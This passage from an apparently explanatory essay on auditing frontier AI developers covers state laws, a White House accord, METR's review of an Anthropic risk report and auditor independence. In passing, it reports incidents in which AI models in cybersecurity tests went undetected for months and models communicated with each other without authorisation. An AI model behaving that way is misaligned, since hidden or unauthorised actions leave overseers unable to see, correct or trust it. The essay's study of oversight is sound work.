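| White House accord | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Penalties, a common auditor and a common method | Voluntary; signed on 29 September 2026 |

The European logging rule covers systems used for purposes such as hiring and credit. The required logs record events while a system operates, so they may show that its answers changed but not who edited a reward weight months earlier. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can request access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. The Commission could therefore be a powerful auditor, but the Act doesn't require it to inspect each change.

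Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three state laws share a template. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and in Illinois the heaviest duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), only a handful of models exceed that training threshold today.

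The Illinois law comes closest to regulating changes. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) lists what a developer must explain in its framework, including how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by staff or outsiders, and how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new review. The list mentions weights but not system prompts, reward settings or classifier thresholds, so a company could leave those out of its definition of a substantial change.

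Auditors in Illinois will check whether each company follows a framework that the company wrote. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet California's law and the EU Code. Its promise of "multi-party approval" for unreleased weights is so vague that an auditor who found any two approvers could hardly report a violation. OpenAI says only that it "may solicit" input from outside experts. It promises to publish material changes to the framework within 30 days, with reasons, in a changelog, but this does not give the public a record of changes to the models.

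In Illinois, companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 72 hours start when the company has learned enough to believe an incident occurred. Such a deadline encourages prompt disclosure but doesn't make a company look for incidents, and nobody noticed Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations for months.

The fines are small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue and about what an AAL-2 audit might cost. The duty to publish a summary of the audit may matter more than the fines, because customers and insurers can read the summary. The full report goes to the state's emergency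 management agency and attorney general, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

Accounts conflict on what audits New York's law requires. NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) says New York required one independent audit, when a developer first became large enough to be covered. Latham & Watkins says the Illinois audit duty has no equivalent in New York or California. The amended New York Act, S.8828, is the text to check before relying on either account.

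California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, focuses on the auditors instead. It proposed requiring people who audit AI systems to enrol with the state and letting others report their misconduct. A public register could help a company find an auditor, but it wouldn't specify which change records the auditor should request.

### The White House accord

In September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a one-page accord. Companies that follow it monitor their models during training and use. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator each check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings. This is a sensible structure for auditing changes, because an engineering manager can't easily suppress a report that goes straight to the board.

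But the accord is brief and nobody can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't create a common, government-appointed auditor or choose a testing method, though the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. One company could satisfy it with a two-week document review and another with a year of live monitoring. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that a new federal "Super Intelligence Force" will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Counting from its announcement on 4 October, that report is due around the start of February 2027.

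### What outside review has found

METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that argued Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with that conclusion but found that the report's evidence did not adequately support it.

Much of the evidence came from a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The overall argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

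METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Outside review worked well here because METR saw some non-public material, published its original criticism, and expected Anthropic to revise the report. Exposing a weak argument is useful even when its conclusion is correct, because the company may use the same argument for its next model.

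The review also shows that what an outside auditor can find depends heavily on the audit's scope. METR judged an argument about what the model could do and did not trace changes through Anthropic's systems. The gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers was still open at the time, but it was unrelated to the section METR reviewed.

Politicians have also sought answers, with less access. On 10 August 2026, US Representative Greg Casar led a letter asking Anthropic about the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic replied on 24 August, and in a second letter Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" and said the company had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions. By Anthropic's account at the time, the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months. Casar saw nothing in the reply to suggest that the company's own systems would ever have caught the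 incidents.

Much as an auditor would, he asked whether Anthropic had collected network logs from the test environments, who was responsible for reading them, and whether anyone had noticed unusual traffic before 23 July. The last question was reasonable because OpenAI had admitted that its staff saw models communicating without authorisation in late May but did not escalate it. Casar also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that the three known incidents were the only ones. Later in September, Anthropic reported a fourth, from January.

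Anthropic had assured Casar that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behaviour. He replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim without the logs. He is right, but releasing the logs publicly could expose the affected organisations and help attackers. An auditor could instead read them in confidence and report whether the claim is true.

### Access without giving away the model

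Companies have good reasons to limit what auditors see. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study, identifies seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model, tampering with it, stolen passwords, and access that continues after the evaluation ends.

An audit of changes avoids some of these risks because it requires approvals, logs and hashes, not a copy of the weights. The auditor's account can be read-only and expire on her last day, and it should appear on the company's list of permissions like any other. The records are still sensitive. Gomez and colleagues warn that details of how controls work can help an attacker get around them. A company can have the auditor read the records on its premises, on a machine that logs what she opens. OpenAI similarly gave the evaluator Apollo Research limited,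 temporary access to the private reasoning of two models.

If a company removes the embarrassing parts of an audit before publishing it, readers can't tell what is missing. A standard form would help because readers would easily notice a blank. The form could include three figures that reveal no trade secrets: the number of releases the auditor sampled, the number that matched their approvals, and the time it took to detect the change she planted.

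### Who checks the auditors?

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the Illinois audits. Its representative said private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, answered that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. His answer addresses whether auditors exist, but not whether two of them would reach the same verdict.

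The objection is stronger for questions of judgment than for checks of records. Two auditors may well disagree about whether a model's catastrophic risk is acceptable, but they should agree on whether a file's hash matches its approval. However, an audit that only matches hashes and signatures would pass a company whose approvers sign changes without reading them. Planted changes are the best protection against this, provided the auditor chooses them and the company doesn't know what they are.

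Desai (2026), writing about the White House accord in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue for a body that would approve standards, inspect auditors' work and revoke their accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal.

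Money is the hardest problem. An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on her findings may still soften them in the hope of being hired again. In other industries, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A specialist auditor of frontier AI would struggle to stay below those limits, because there are so few companies to audit. If five companies paid it equally and it had no other work, each would provide 20%.

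One alternative is for every large developer to pay into a shared fund. A regulator or independent body would assign the auditors and pay them from the fund, so no developer could dismiss an auditor for a critical report. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives like this by the end of 2026. Under the Illinois law and the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor.
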